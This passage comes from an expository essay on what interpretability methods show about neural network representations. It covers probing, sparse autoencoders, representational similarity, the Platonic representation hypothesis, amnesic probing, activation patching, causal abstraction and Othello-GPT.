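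Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. "Weak" seems fair, because the model might have features for regions larger than countries, and a "Southeast Asia" feature would help a probe place Thailand even if it hadn't been trained on Thailand. The evidence for dates is stronger, since leaving out a whole century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. The evidence for New York is poor, since the error when a borough was left out was 0.433, which is not much better than guessing.

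Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, returned to the same data with a different kind of probe. An ordinary probe tests whether the activations predict the year. Modell's probe searches for whichever smooth functions of the year the activations predict best. It minimises

the sum of (f(z) − w · h − b)², plus penalties for large weights and for a wiggly f,

where z is the year and the probe chooses f as well as w and b. (It requires f to vary by a fixed amount, because otherwise a constant f would fit perfectly.) In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Modell found many such functions, and the activations predicted some of them more accurately than the year itself. Simple combinations of these functions approximately picked out single decades. For places in the United States, they picked out many of the states.

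On this picture, dates lie along a curve that bends through many dimensions, and the straight line in the 2023 study is one projection of it. This shows how much an ordinary probe's result depends on the quantity the researcher chose to predict. It doesn't answer the objection about countries, because a probe could read off states from either a curved sheet of locations or a separate feature for each state. A structural correspondence needs a relation that later layers respond to, and the candidates now include closeness in years and membership of the same decade.

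### Whether co-occurrence in text is enough

Another objection is that Llama 2 may have learned only which names go together. Writers tend to mention neighbouring towns together, so a record of which names appear near each other would already contain a rough map. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that recovered approximate coordinates from such statistics, and one of the works they cite did something similar for Middle-earth, the setting of *The Lord of the Rings*.

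They reply that the earlier studies covered a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. This is some evidence that Llama 2 does more than track co-occurrence, but those studies used different places and simpler methods, so we can't infer from them how well co-occurrence alone would do on 39,585 places.

A language model's map of the world may represent real places even though it must come from the statistics of text. People who have never left home also learn geography from books, and their beliefs are about the places. A more serious objection is that the activations might carry information about which names occur together (a proximal matter) rather than where towns are (a distal one), and probing cannot distinguish the two while they vary together. Researchers could test cases where they differ, such as two villages 5 km apart on either side of a closed border that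 are rarely mentioned in the same text. If the probe put the villages far apart, that would favour the proximal reading. If it put them close together, the model would have combined other clues to get the distance right, as it would need to if its task depended on distance. Even then, we would have to know what the later layers do with the result.

Gurnee and Tegmark say that a successful probe does not imply that the model uses what the probe finds, so they also change the activation of a single neuron that tracks release dates. Modell adds vectors along the curve of dates. Both report that these interventions change the dates the model predicts, which is evidence about use that the probes alone don't provide.

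### What the labels contribute

A probe can only find the features its labels describe. The horse unit's firing fits the labels "horse or cow at dusk" and "picture with that outline" better than it fits "horse", so choosing the label a probe predicts best would bring back the disjunction problem.

Usable information can also be measured for a single input, which brings it closer to a notion of error. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes that this pointwise measure, unlike the average, can be negative, which happens when a decoder would have done better to ignore the input. For the horse unit, we divide the probability that the decoder gives the true label after seeing the unit by the probability it would have given without seeing it, then take the base-2 logarithm. When the unit fires for a horse, the probability of "horse" rises from 0.40 to 0.90, a gain of about 1.2 bits. When it fires for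 a cow at dusk, the probability of "no horse" falls from 0.60 to 0.10, a loss of about 2.6 bits. The measure is therefore negative for exactly the firings we wanted to count as mistakes. But if we change the label to "horse or cow at dusk", the same firings become a gain of about 1.2 bits. The measure can identify misleading firings only after someone has decided what the unit is supposed to be about.

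Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers need to know the true answers to train a probe. They have these answers for artificial domains such as the board game Othello, where a program can list the contents of every square, but often not for realistic domains. He adds that probing works for states that resemble beliefs, which we can compare with the world, but that it is unclear how to extend it to goals.

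Training a probe on true labels can also hide a network's mistakes. Suppose a researcher probes the whole layer that contains the horse unit, and other units in the layer respond to horns. The probe will learn to use those units, and may classify all 40 of the dusk cows correctly while the network still classifies them as horses. If the later layers use only the horse unit, a researcher who reports that the layer represents horses with perfect accuracy is describing a better detector than the one the network uses.

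## What matching features shows

A probe can find only the properties that a researcher has thought to label. Many interpretability researchers now start instead with an algorithm that picks out candidate features from a network's activations, then try to match each feature to a human concept. Other researchers match whole networks to one another, to brains, or to people's judgements of similarity. A good match of either kind can look like evidence of what a network represents.

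### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It redescribes each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic had released that March. For a list of activations x, the strength of feature i is

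fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ),

where eᵢ is a list of weights and cᵢ is a constant. The autoencoder then reconstructs the activations as

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …,

where each dᵢ is a direction in activation space and b is a constant list. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖ over all features).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active for a given token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

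This loss has no term for the world or for what the network's later layers do. Suppose a layer marks horses by adding 1 along one direction and grass by adding 1 along another at right angles to it, and horses and grass appear only together in the training photographs. A dictionary with a feature for each has a penalty of 2λ per photograph of the pair. Using a single feature along the diagonal reconstructs the activations just as well and reduces the penalty to √2 × λ, or about 1.41λ. Training will therefore favor a single "horse on grass" feature, even if the later layers use the two directions separately. Adding photographs of horses on sand would favor separate features, so the dictionary depends on the data as well as on the network.

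### Labelling the Golden Gate Bridge feature

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. For one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the top 20 passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also fired for the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and for pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder used to find the feature was trained only on activations from text.

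To check the label, Templeton and colleagues asked a second model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 activations of the feature from 0, for text unrelated to the label, to 3, for text that the label describes cleanly. Strong activations scored highly, while weaker ones included text about other bridges and tourist attractions. This measures specificity, or how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires. They found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present, and left most of that work for later. The horse unit has a specificity of 0.90, which fell short of Dretske's standard for indicating horses, and a sensitivity of 380/400, or 0.95.

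Looking only at the strongest activations can hide the disjunction problem. Suppose the horse unit fires at strength 1 for horses and 0.4 for cows at dusk. The top 20 photographs will all show horses, so a researcher will write "horse" without seeing a cow. The label may be right, but the researcher has missed the cows and has no reason to count them as errors. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives some idea of how much this matters. Its labels scored significantly lower on randomly chosen text than on a mixture that included the top activations, although they still did better than labels for the baselines.

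Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the bridge feature's weak activations. Their strength might reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is relevant, or the bridge might be the central example of a looser concept. The autoencoder might have failed to separate two features, nearby directions might interfere with one another, or the label might be slightly wrong. Firing weakly for another San Francisco landmark is correct if the concept is loose and presumably a mistake if the cause is interference, but the ratings are the same in both cases.

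A more informative test uses inputs that fit one possible label but not another. Another feature in the same model fired at a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It also fired at the same misspelling in two other programming languages but not in ordinary English, which ruled out the label "typo". It fired at division by zero too, which ruled out "typo in code". Templeton and colleagues concluded that the feature represents a broad range of errors in code. This method can rule out only the labels that somebody thinks of.

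Fixing the bridge feature at ten times its maximum strength made the model begin to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects the output in a way that fits its label, which the top 20 passages could not show. But ordinary text never drives the feature that high, and a model that represented the bridge accurately would not claim to be it. The result also fits the label "text about the Golden Gate Bridge" about as well as it fits "the Golden Gate Bridge".

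### Scoring labels automatically

Nobody can check millions of labels by hand. In the usual procedure, one language model writes a label from a feature's top inputs, and a second model uses the label to predict which of a new set of inputs activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as

(number of inputs predicted correctly) / (number of inputs tested).

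Suppose we score the horse unit on 50 photographs that make it fire and 50 that do not, drawn at random from the original 1,000. With the label "horse", a perfect judge should get about 45 of the first group and 48 of the second right, for a score of about 0.94. "Horse or cow at dusk" should score about 0.97, and "picture with that outline" 1. This procedure ranks the three readings in the same order as counting errors did, because both methods treat every firing as correct.

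Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that a good score shows that a description predicts when a feature activates on new text, but doesn't confirm that the feature has a causal role. When an autoencoder succeeds, its dictionary reconstructs the activations from few features, though other dictionaries might also do so.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

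Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a good score requires a trained model. They copied models from Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the copies' trained weights with random numbers. They then trained autoencoders on both the trained and random models and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In their main measure, called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fall on tokens that activate the feature.

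For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of each token's usual list, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the random models score well because each word always enters the network as the same list of numbers, as it does in the trained models. Random layers change the list for "horse", for example, but tend to keep it distinct from the lists for other words. An autoencoder can then find a feature that fires for "horse", and the label "the word 'horse'" will predict very well when it fires.

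The label correctly describes what triggers the feature, and the feature carries information about the text. But the random network has not acquired any function through training, and its later layers do nothing useful with the information. A feature can therefore score highly and meet Harding's information criterion but fail the criterion of use. According to teleosemantics, the feature would not represent anything.

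Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activations spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers deal with more abstract matters. In the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The average label score did not reflect this difference because a label for a single word can be as accurate as a label for an abstract concept such as deception.

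Earlier studies had found that label scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones, and that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, so the overlap does not occur in every case. They suggest that language may be a special case because words for unusual concepts are themselves unusual, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare on the board.

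Another reply is to change the test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features from CLIP, a network trained on images paired with captions, with concepts that people have already marked in photographs, many of them of birds. The paper's matching scores dropped sharply when it replaced trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations. This answers a slightly different worry, since the autoencoder is untrained here rather than the network beneath it. Like probing, the method can find only concepts that somebody has annotated.

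### Whether the features belong to the network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. In one version, they set the dictionary's directions at random, froze them, and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In another, they trained the directions too, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

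The second version had an average label score of 0.88, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. It did as well or better at editing facts, a test in which a researcher tries to make the model output that Paris is in Japan without changing its other outputs about Paris. These results are less damaging than they look, because the second version had plenty of room to learn. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. In this model's 2,304-dimensional space, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, but a random direction that turns 37 degrees towards a meaningful one can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it.

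When the directions were completely fixed, editing scores fell from about 0.73 to between 0.57 and 0.62. Even so, this version and the ordinary autoencoder both scored 0.70 on a test that uses a single feature to predict a property such as the sentiment of a review. Korznikov and colleagues think chance may explain some of this, because a dictionary of 73,728 features is likely to contain one that happens to correlate with any given property. They describe their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against autoencoders.

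They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the features they were built from.

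Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to compare against. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights often share fewer than half their features, although the frequent and clear ones tend to recur. Larger dictionaries may also split one feature into several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that this is a defect. Biologists describe an organism in terms of cells or organs depending on what they want to explain, and a network may likewise have several good decompositions.

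That seems right for explanation, but it doesn't make every dictionary equally good as a list of vehicles. The later layers receive the activations, not the autoencoder's description of them, and they respond to some directions more than others regardless of which dictionary a researcher chooses. On a theory like Shea's, "horse on grass" is a vehicle only if the later layers are sensitive to that combination.

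### Comparing two networks

Individual units or features in one network may have no obvious counterparts in another. Researchers therefore compare the relations among inputs, for example by checking whether two photographs that produce similar internal states in one network also do so in the other.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, starts with a table of dissimilarities for each system. The entry D(i, j) says how different the activations for inputs i and j are, for example by the distance between them. The score is the correlation between the two tables over all pairs of inputs,

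RSA(A, B) = corr(D_A(i, j), D_B(i, j)),

and researchers often correlate the ranks of the entries instead of their sizes.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses similarities. For each network, one subtracts every unit's average from its activations. K(i, j) is then the result of multiplying the first network's activations for inputs i and j unit by unit and adding the products, and L(i, j) is the same for the second network. The score is

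CKA = ΣK(i, j)L(i, j) / √(ΣK(i, j)² × ΣL(i, j)²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. It is 1 if the two tables are proportional.

Swapping the two networks leaves both scores unchanged, so the symmetry objection applies to them as it does to any resemblance.

The scores are equally unhelpful about error. Suppose three networks each have one unit, and we show them three photographs.

| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Network C |
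|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cow by day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow at dusk | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B match perfectly, with a CKA and an RSA of 1. A and C have a CKA of 0.25 and an RSA of −0.5. If all three are supposed to detect horses, A and B make the same mistake, and C, which gets every photograph right, matches neither of them. If A and B are instead supposed to warn drivers about animals on the road at dusk, they may have made no mistake, but their CKA and RSA are still 1.

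Newman's objection that some relation will always match is weaker here, because the researcher fixes the relation in advance and pairs activations that come from the same input. But the shared inputs can produce a match. Random layers tend to preserve some of the similarities in their input, so two untrained networks given the same photographs may both have similar activations for the same pairs of photographs just because those pairs have similar pixels.

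### Colours learned from text

A comparison with human judgements looks more promising, because we know roughly what the judgements are about. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared how language models trained only on text arrange colour terms with how people perceive the colours. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports their finding that distances between colours in the models closely mirror the perceived distances, and that the match tended to improve with larger models.

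Huh and colleagues reproduced the result. They also arranged colours by how often they occur together in a collection of small photographs, without using any text, and got roughly the same layout. They take this as evidence that text and images lead to the same structure because both come from the same world.

The study shows that a model can learn the structure of colour experience without visual input. But as with the map of places in Llama 2, we would expect the match whether the model's states represent colours or only the use of colour words. The photographs add less support than they seem to, because the layout from images may resemble the layout from text for a different reason. Shading usually changes gradually across a surface, so neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and this could produce the layout from images. The study also leaves open whether later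 processing in the models depends on the distances between colours.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues cite the colour result as support for their Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different networks are converging on one statistical model of reality. They compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. They also compared image networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, and found that better language models matched the image networks more closely.

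Their main score measures how much two networks agree about which inputs are similar. For each captioned picture, they list the k pictures most similar to it according to the image network, and the k captions most similar to its caption according to the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. The highest score between language and vision was about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or weak. With k = 10 and 1,024 pairs, a score of 0.16 means that the lists share about 1.6 neighbours out of ten on average. Unrelated networks would share about 0.1, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete.

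They also give a mathematical argument for convergence. Imagine a world that consists of separate events, some of which tend to occur close together. Suppose horses appear in 10 per cent of moments, stables in 10 per cent, and both in 4 per cent. If they were independent, both would appear in 1 per cent. The pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))),

is therefore log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Huh and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a network that learns to tell pairs that occurred together from random pairs will arrange its activations so that the similarity of a and b equals their PMI, up to a constant. If each event produces exactly one image and one description, and no two events share either, then images and descriptions occur together exactly as often as the events do. The image network and the language model will both arrive at the same table of similarities,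 which is also the table for the world.

If events and observations correspond one to one, the problem of content doesn't arise. No two events produce the same image, so a cow at dusk never looks like a horse. Images then have the same statistics as events, so it makes no difference to the argument whether the network represents images or the world. Huh and colleagues accept that real observations lose information. For example, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that a network with poorer data will match one with richer data only up to the amount of information their inputs share. In support, they found that longer, more detailed captions gave a closer match with image networks.

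Several critics have questioned what the networks are supposed to be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations cannot converge on a sequence of events, because a sequence of events is not a representation. It defends the weaker claim that networks' representations are aligned with one another. The table of PMI values seems to partly answer the objection, since a network's similarities could converge on it. But Huh and colleagues say it is only one candidate, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on any. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders rest on a similar idea, that learning recovers the hidden causes of the data, with the added assumption that few causes are active at once.

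### Similarity by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can seem more alike because they are wider and deeper, regardless of what they learned. If a layer has many more units than there are inputs, the activations for different inputs tend to lie almost at right angles, so each input is similar to itself and to little else. The tables for two unrelated networks will both show that pattern, and CKA will be high. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two networks with 30 layers each, that is the best of 900 comparisons, and it may be high by chance.

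Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They paired each image with a random caption, recalculated the best match, and repeated this 200 times to see how high the score could go by chance. They then counted only the part of the real score above a threshold based on the shuffled scores. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models and measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour score.

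They conclude that networks are converging on which things are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student, and present it as a refinement of Huh and colleagues' claim. As with the four towns, agreement about neighbours is the weaker constraint, because which towns are neighbours doesn't determine that Corley is 20 km from Barton.

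Landau and Keren cite this correction in support of their criticism, saying it shows that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, because larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental matches. But accidental matches are a different problem from disjunction. The correction removes similarity that does not depend on which caption goes with which image. A mistake that two networks share does depend on the pairing, so it survives the correction along with whatever the networks have got right.

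Landau and Keren's own proposal addresses shared mistakes. They suggest looking at what similar activations do in each network when it performs a task. If network A's later layers use its unit to label horses and network B's later layers use the matching unit to warn drivers, the two units could represent different things even if their activations match perfectly.

### Translating without paired examples

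Huh and colleagues expected that if networks were converging, it would be possible to translate between them without examples of matching inputs. In 2025, Jha and colleagues reported doing this for text embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to summarise a passage. They had embeddings from two models but no record of which ones came from the same passage. They trained a translator to turn the first model's embeddings into ones that looked like the second model's, and to recover the originals when it translated back. The translations were close to the second model's actual embeddings of the same passages.

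This result is more impressive than a high CKA because, in the earlier comparisons, the researcher supplied the pairing by giving both networks the same inputs. Here the translator derived the pairing from the arrangement of the embeddings, as one could from the spacing of the four towns. The two models' arrangements must therefore share much fine detail.

The result still connects one model's embeddings only with another's, and the translation between them works in both directions. Someone could work out how to translate between two unfamiliar languages by comparing which words occur near each other, without learning what any of the words refer to. Both models also learned from text, probably including much of the same text, so their embeddings could match because of how people write, regardless of what the world is like.

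### The case for a shared world

The best evidence that convergence reflects the world comes from comparing networks given different kinds of input. Similar pixels cannot explain why a language model that has never received an image agrees with an image network. Random layers would not produce the agreement either, since captions with similar spelling need not belong to similar pictures. The neighbour score remains above chance after Gröger and colleagues' correction, and it is higher for more capable language models and more detailed captions. Huh and colleagues also cite work in which a single linear map allowed a language model's own later layers to use an image network's activations to answer questions about pictures.

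A natural explanation is that both networks learned from the same things through different kinds of data. A horse can be the distal cause of both a photograph and a written description, even though the two have no proximal features in common, such as pixels or spelling. If two networks match when their training data share only distal causes, that is some evidence that the information they share is about distal things. Two networks trained on the same photographs could not provide this evidence, however well they matched, because they would also share the proximal input.

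However, people influence both kinds of training data. They decide what to photograph and what to write about, and they wrote the captions that pair images with text. If photographers and writers both tend to put cows on grass, an image network and a language model will both place cows near grass. The two will match well, but both may be wrong about a cow on a beach. Training on images and text together also affects the match. CLIP, which learned from images with captions, matched language models better than other image networks did, and the match got worse after further training on image labels alone.

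Researchers could separate the two explanations by training an image network on pictures that nobody chose to take, such as those from fixed wildlife cameras. If this network matched a language model as well as one trained on people's photographs did, photographers' habits could not explain the match. The match would be good evidence that both networks had picked up relations among things in the world. We still would not know whether a state that fires for a dark shape in a field means "horse", since a writer who passed the same field at dusk might also have mistaken the shape for a horse.

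## What intervening on internal states shows

Probes, feature labels and similarity scores show what a state correlates with. To find out whether a network uses a state, researchers have to change the state and check whether the output changes.

Joshi and colleagues use a language model that refuses some requests to explain why a probe can't show whether a layer causes the model's output. Suppose a probe on one layer predicts refusals accurately. That layer may be producing the refusals, or an earlier layer may be responding to something else, such as the mention of a weapon, and affecting both the probed layer and the output by separate routes. The probe's data are the same in both cases. If a researcher changes the probed layer's activations and leaves everything before them alone, the rate of refusals should change only if that layer is producing them.

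Joshi and colleagues borrow three levels of claim from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: that two things vary together, that changing one changes the other on average, and that changing one would have changed the other in a particular case. Evidence for a claim at one level does not establish a claim at the next. For example, a probe may be accurate even though pushing activations along its direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour.

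Neuroscientists can rarely change a brain state precisely enough to run such tests. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that with an artificial network, the only limit is how much computing power the tools need.

### Removing a property

One test is to delete a property from the activations and see what goes wrong. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then removed from the activations whatever the probe was using. For a single direction w of length 1, the new activations are

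h′ = h − (w · h)w.

For example, if the activations are 2, 1 and −1 and the weights w are 0.6, 0.8 and 0, the activations lie 2 units along w. Subtracting 2w leaves 0.8, −0.6 and −1, which lie 0 units along w. Other directions may still carry the property, so the researchers trained a new probe on what was left, removed what that probe used, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than guessing the most common label. They then gave the altered activations to BERT's final step, which predicts the word at each position.

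Deleting directions can do damage regardless of what information they contain. Elazar and colleagues therefore also deleted the same number of random directions. If that did as much harm, they did not count the original result as evidence that the model used the deleted information. Before any deletion, BERT reproduced about 94 per cent of the words when given the whole sentence.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Words correct without the property (%) | Words correct without random directions (%) |
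|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected where phrases began and ended far better than chance, but deleting this information made BERT's predictions very slightly better, so BERT's final step apparently doesn't use it. Earlier layers may use it, since deleting it from some middle layers reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words.

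The results for part of speech are good evidence that the network uses the property, especially when words are sorted into 12 types. Deleting the information about these types lowered accuracy by about 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. Elazar and colleagues also retrained the final step with the deleted property supplied as an explicit label beside the activations. Accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the missing property caused the drop.

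The errors were also of the expected kind. In the version with hidden words, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3 to 16.6 per cent, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9 to 34.3. Where BERT had predicted "and", "of" and "a", it now predicted "rotate", "say" and "final". Harding's test for use requires this sort of specific damage.

The evidence about grammatical relations is much weaker than the drop to 7.1 per cent suggests. This version of BERT has 768 units per layer, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30, and deleting directions at random did nearly as much harm. When words were hidden, both deletions left the same accuracy, 4.67 per cent, which by the researchers' own rule is no evidence that the model uses grammatical relations.

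The method can also miss a property that a network uses, because it deletes only what a linear probe can find. In the earlier example, the next layer computes the difference between units A and B as |A − B|. A linear probe on A and B finds nothing, so the method would delete nothing, even though the next layer uses the property. Something like this may happen in BERT. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, losing only 6 to 13 points.

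Deleting a state also can't settle what it represents. If the horse unit were silenced on all 1,000 photographs, the network would miss the 380 horses it had recognised but stop mislabelling 40 cows, so the number of correct labels would fall from 940 to 600. This would show that the unit matters, but not whether it represents "horse" or "horse or cow at dusk", because silencing it would have the same effect in either case.

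### Swapping in a state from another input

Patching replaces a state instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the network on one input, called the source, and saves the activations at one point in the network. They then run it on a second input, called the base, replace the activations at that point with the saved ones, and run the remaining layers. If the output changes as we would expect from the source, the copied activations caused the change.

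The model that plans journeys between four towns subtracts one score from another. For the journey from Corley to Barton, it computes 1 − 3 = −2 and outputs "go west". If we replace Barton's pattern with Denham's, it computes 6 − 3 = 3 and outputs "go east". This shows that the model uses the patterns, but not that it uses their scores. The rival model, which memorised an answer for each pair of towns, would also output "go east", because it would look up the answer for Corley and Denham.

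We can tell the two apart by copying only Denham's score into Barton's pattern and leaving the rest of the pattern unchanged. The planner will output "go east". The rival, if it recognises patterns by their other directions, will still output "go west". We could also set the score to 4.5, which matches no town. The planner should then send a traveller east from Corley and west from Denham, as it would if there were a town at 45 km. If it does, that would be strong evidence that the later layers use the correspondence between scores and positions, as Shea's theory requires.

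But no town name ever produced a score of 4.5. Ordinary patching avoids this problem by using only values the network reaches on real inputs, although copying one part of a pattern can still create a combination that no input would produce. The results also depend on which inputs the researcher tries. For the model that refuses requests, Joshi and colleagues say that a successful intervention shows only an effect on refusals under the tested conditions. Other mechanisms may also produce refusals, and the intervention may not work on new ways of tricking the model.

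### Comparing a network with an algorithm

With a full hypothesis about how a network solves a task, a researcher can predict the result of every swap. Geiger and colleagues describe both the network and the hypothesised algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule that computes each variable from others. In their example, the algorithm takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and has three steps:

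B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise;
B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise;
C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise.

The network's first layer has four units, which compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). The first two units have equal values only when x₁ = x₂, so we can map equal values to B₁ = 1, and map the other two units to B₂ in the same way. Suppose later layers output 0 if both pairs of inputs match or neither does, and a positive number otherwise. We read an output of 0 as C = 1.

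Let the base input be 1, 0, 1, 1 and the source input be 1, 1, 0, 1. In each, one pair matches and the other doesn't, so the algorithm and the network both give C = 0. We then copy B₁ from the source to the base. In the algorithm, B₁ becomes 1, B₂ is already 1, and C changes to 1. In the network, the first layer's activations change from 1, 0, 0, 0 to 0, 0, 0, 0, and the output becomes 0, which we also read as C = 1. The algorithm correctly predicts the network's answer after the change, even though neither input gives that answer by itself.

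Researchers call these matched swaps interchange interventions, and they measure success by

interchange accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree) / (swaps tested).

Perfect agreement is an instance of a more general condition,

τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions. The condition requires that we get the same result whether we change the network and then translate, or translate and then change the algorithm. When it holds, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This is a stricter standard than matching outputs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, because two systems can give the same answers by different steps.

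The condition still depends on how we divide a system into variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a second system that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer. It has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but we can define one, because the second pair matches exactly when the two existing variables are equal. With this new variable, the second system counts as running the original algorithm. To set the new variable to 1, we have to set the final-answer variable to whatever value the first-pair variable has. Whether the system has a state for the second pair depends on whether we accept that as a single intervention.

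### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of interventions to test for a representation involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore change discs far from the one just placed, and working out which moves are legal requires knowing the colours on the board.

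In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in 20 million computer-generated games of Othello, whose moves were legal but otherwise random. Each game was a list of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". The model had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each tile on which a player can place a disc. Nobody gave it the rules, a picture of the board, or even the information that C4 is next to C5.

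On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. There are far too many possible games to memorise. As a further check, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

They then probed the model for the state of each tile (black, white or empty). Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4 per cent, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on an untrained copy. Probes with a hidden layer got the error rate down to 1.7 per cent, compared with 25.4 per cent at best on an untrained copy.

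The contrast with the untrained copy suggests that training made the board easier to decode. But, as Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it.

Li and colleagues therefore edited the board inside the model. For each test, they took a partial game and chose one tile to change, for example E6 from white to black. They adjusted the model's activations by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights and the probe fixed, until the probe's output for that tile changed. They got their best results by starting at the fourth layer and repeating the edit at every later layer. A single edit was unlikely to last, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the tile to its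 original colour.

For an edited board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the model's N most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. Over 1,000 positions, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors per position, or about six illegal moves per 100 positions. Without the edit, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors per position when scored against the edited board.

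They also tried 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The average was even lower, at 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The model can't have learned what to do on these boards by memorizing similar ones from training. It seems to apply something like the rules of Othello to whatever board its activations encode.

### The board as "mine" and "yours"

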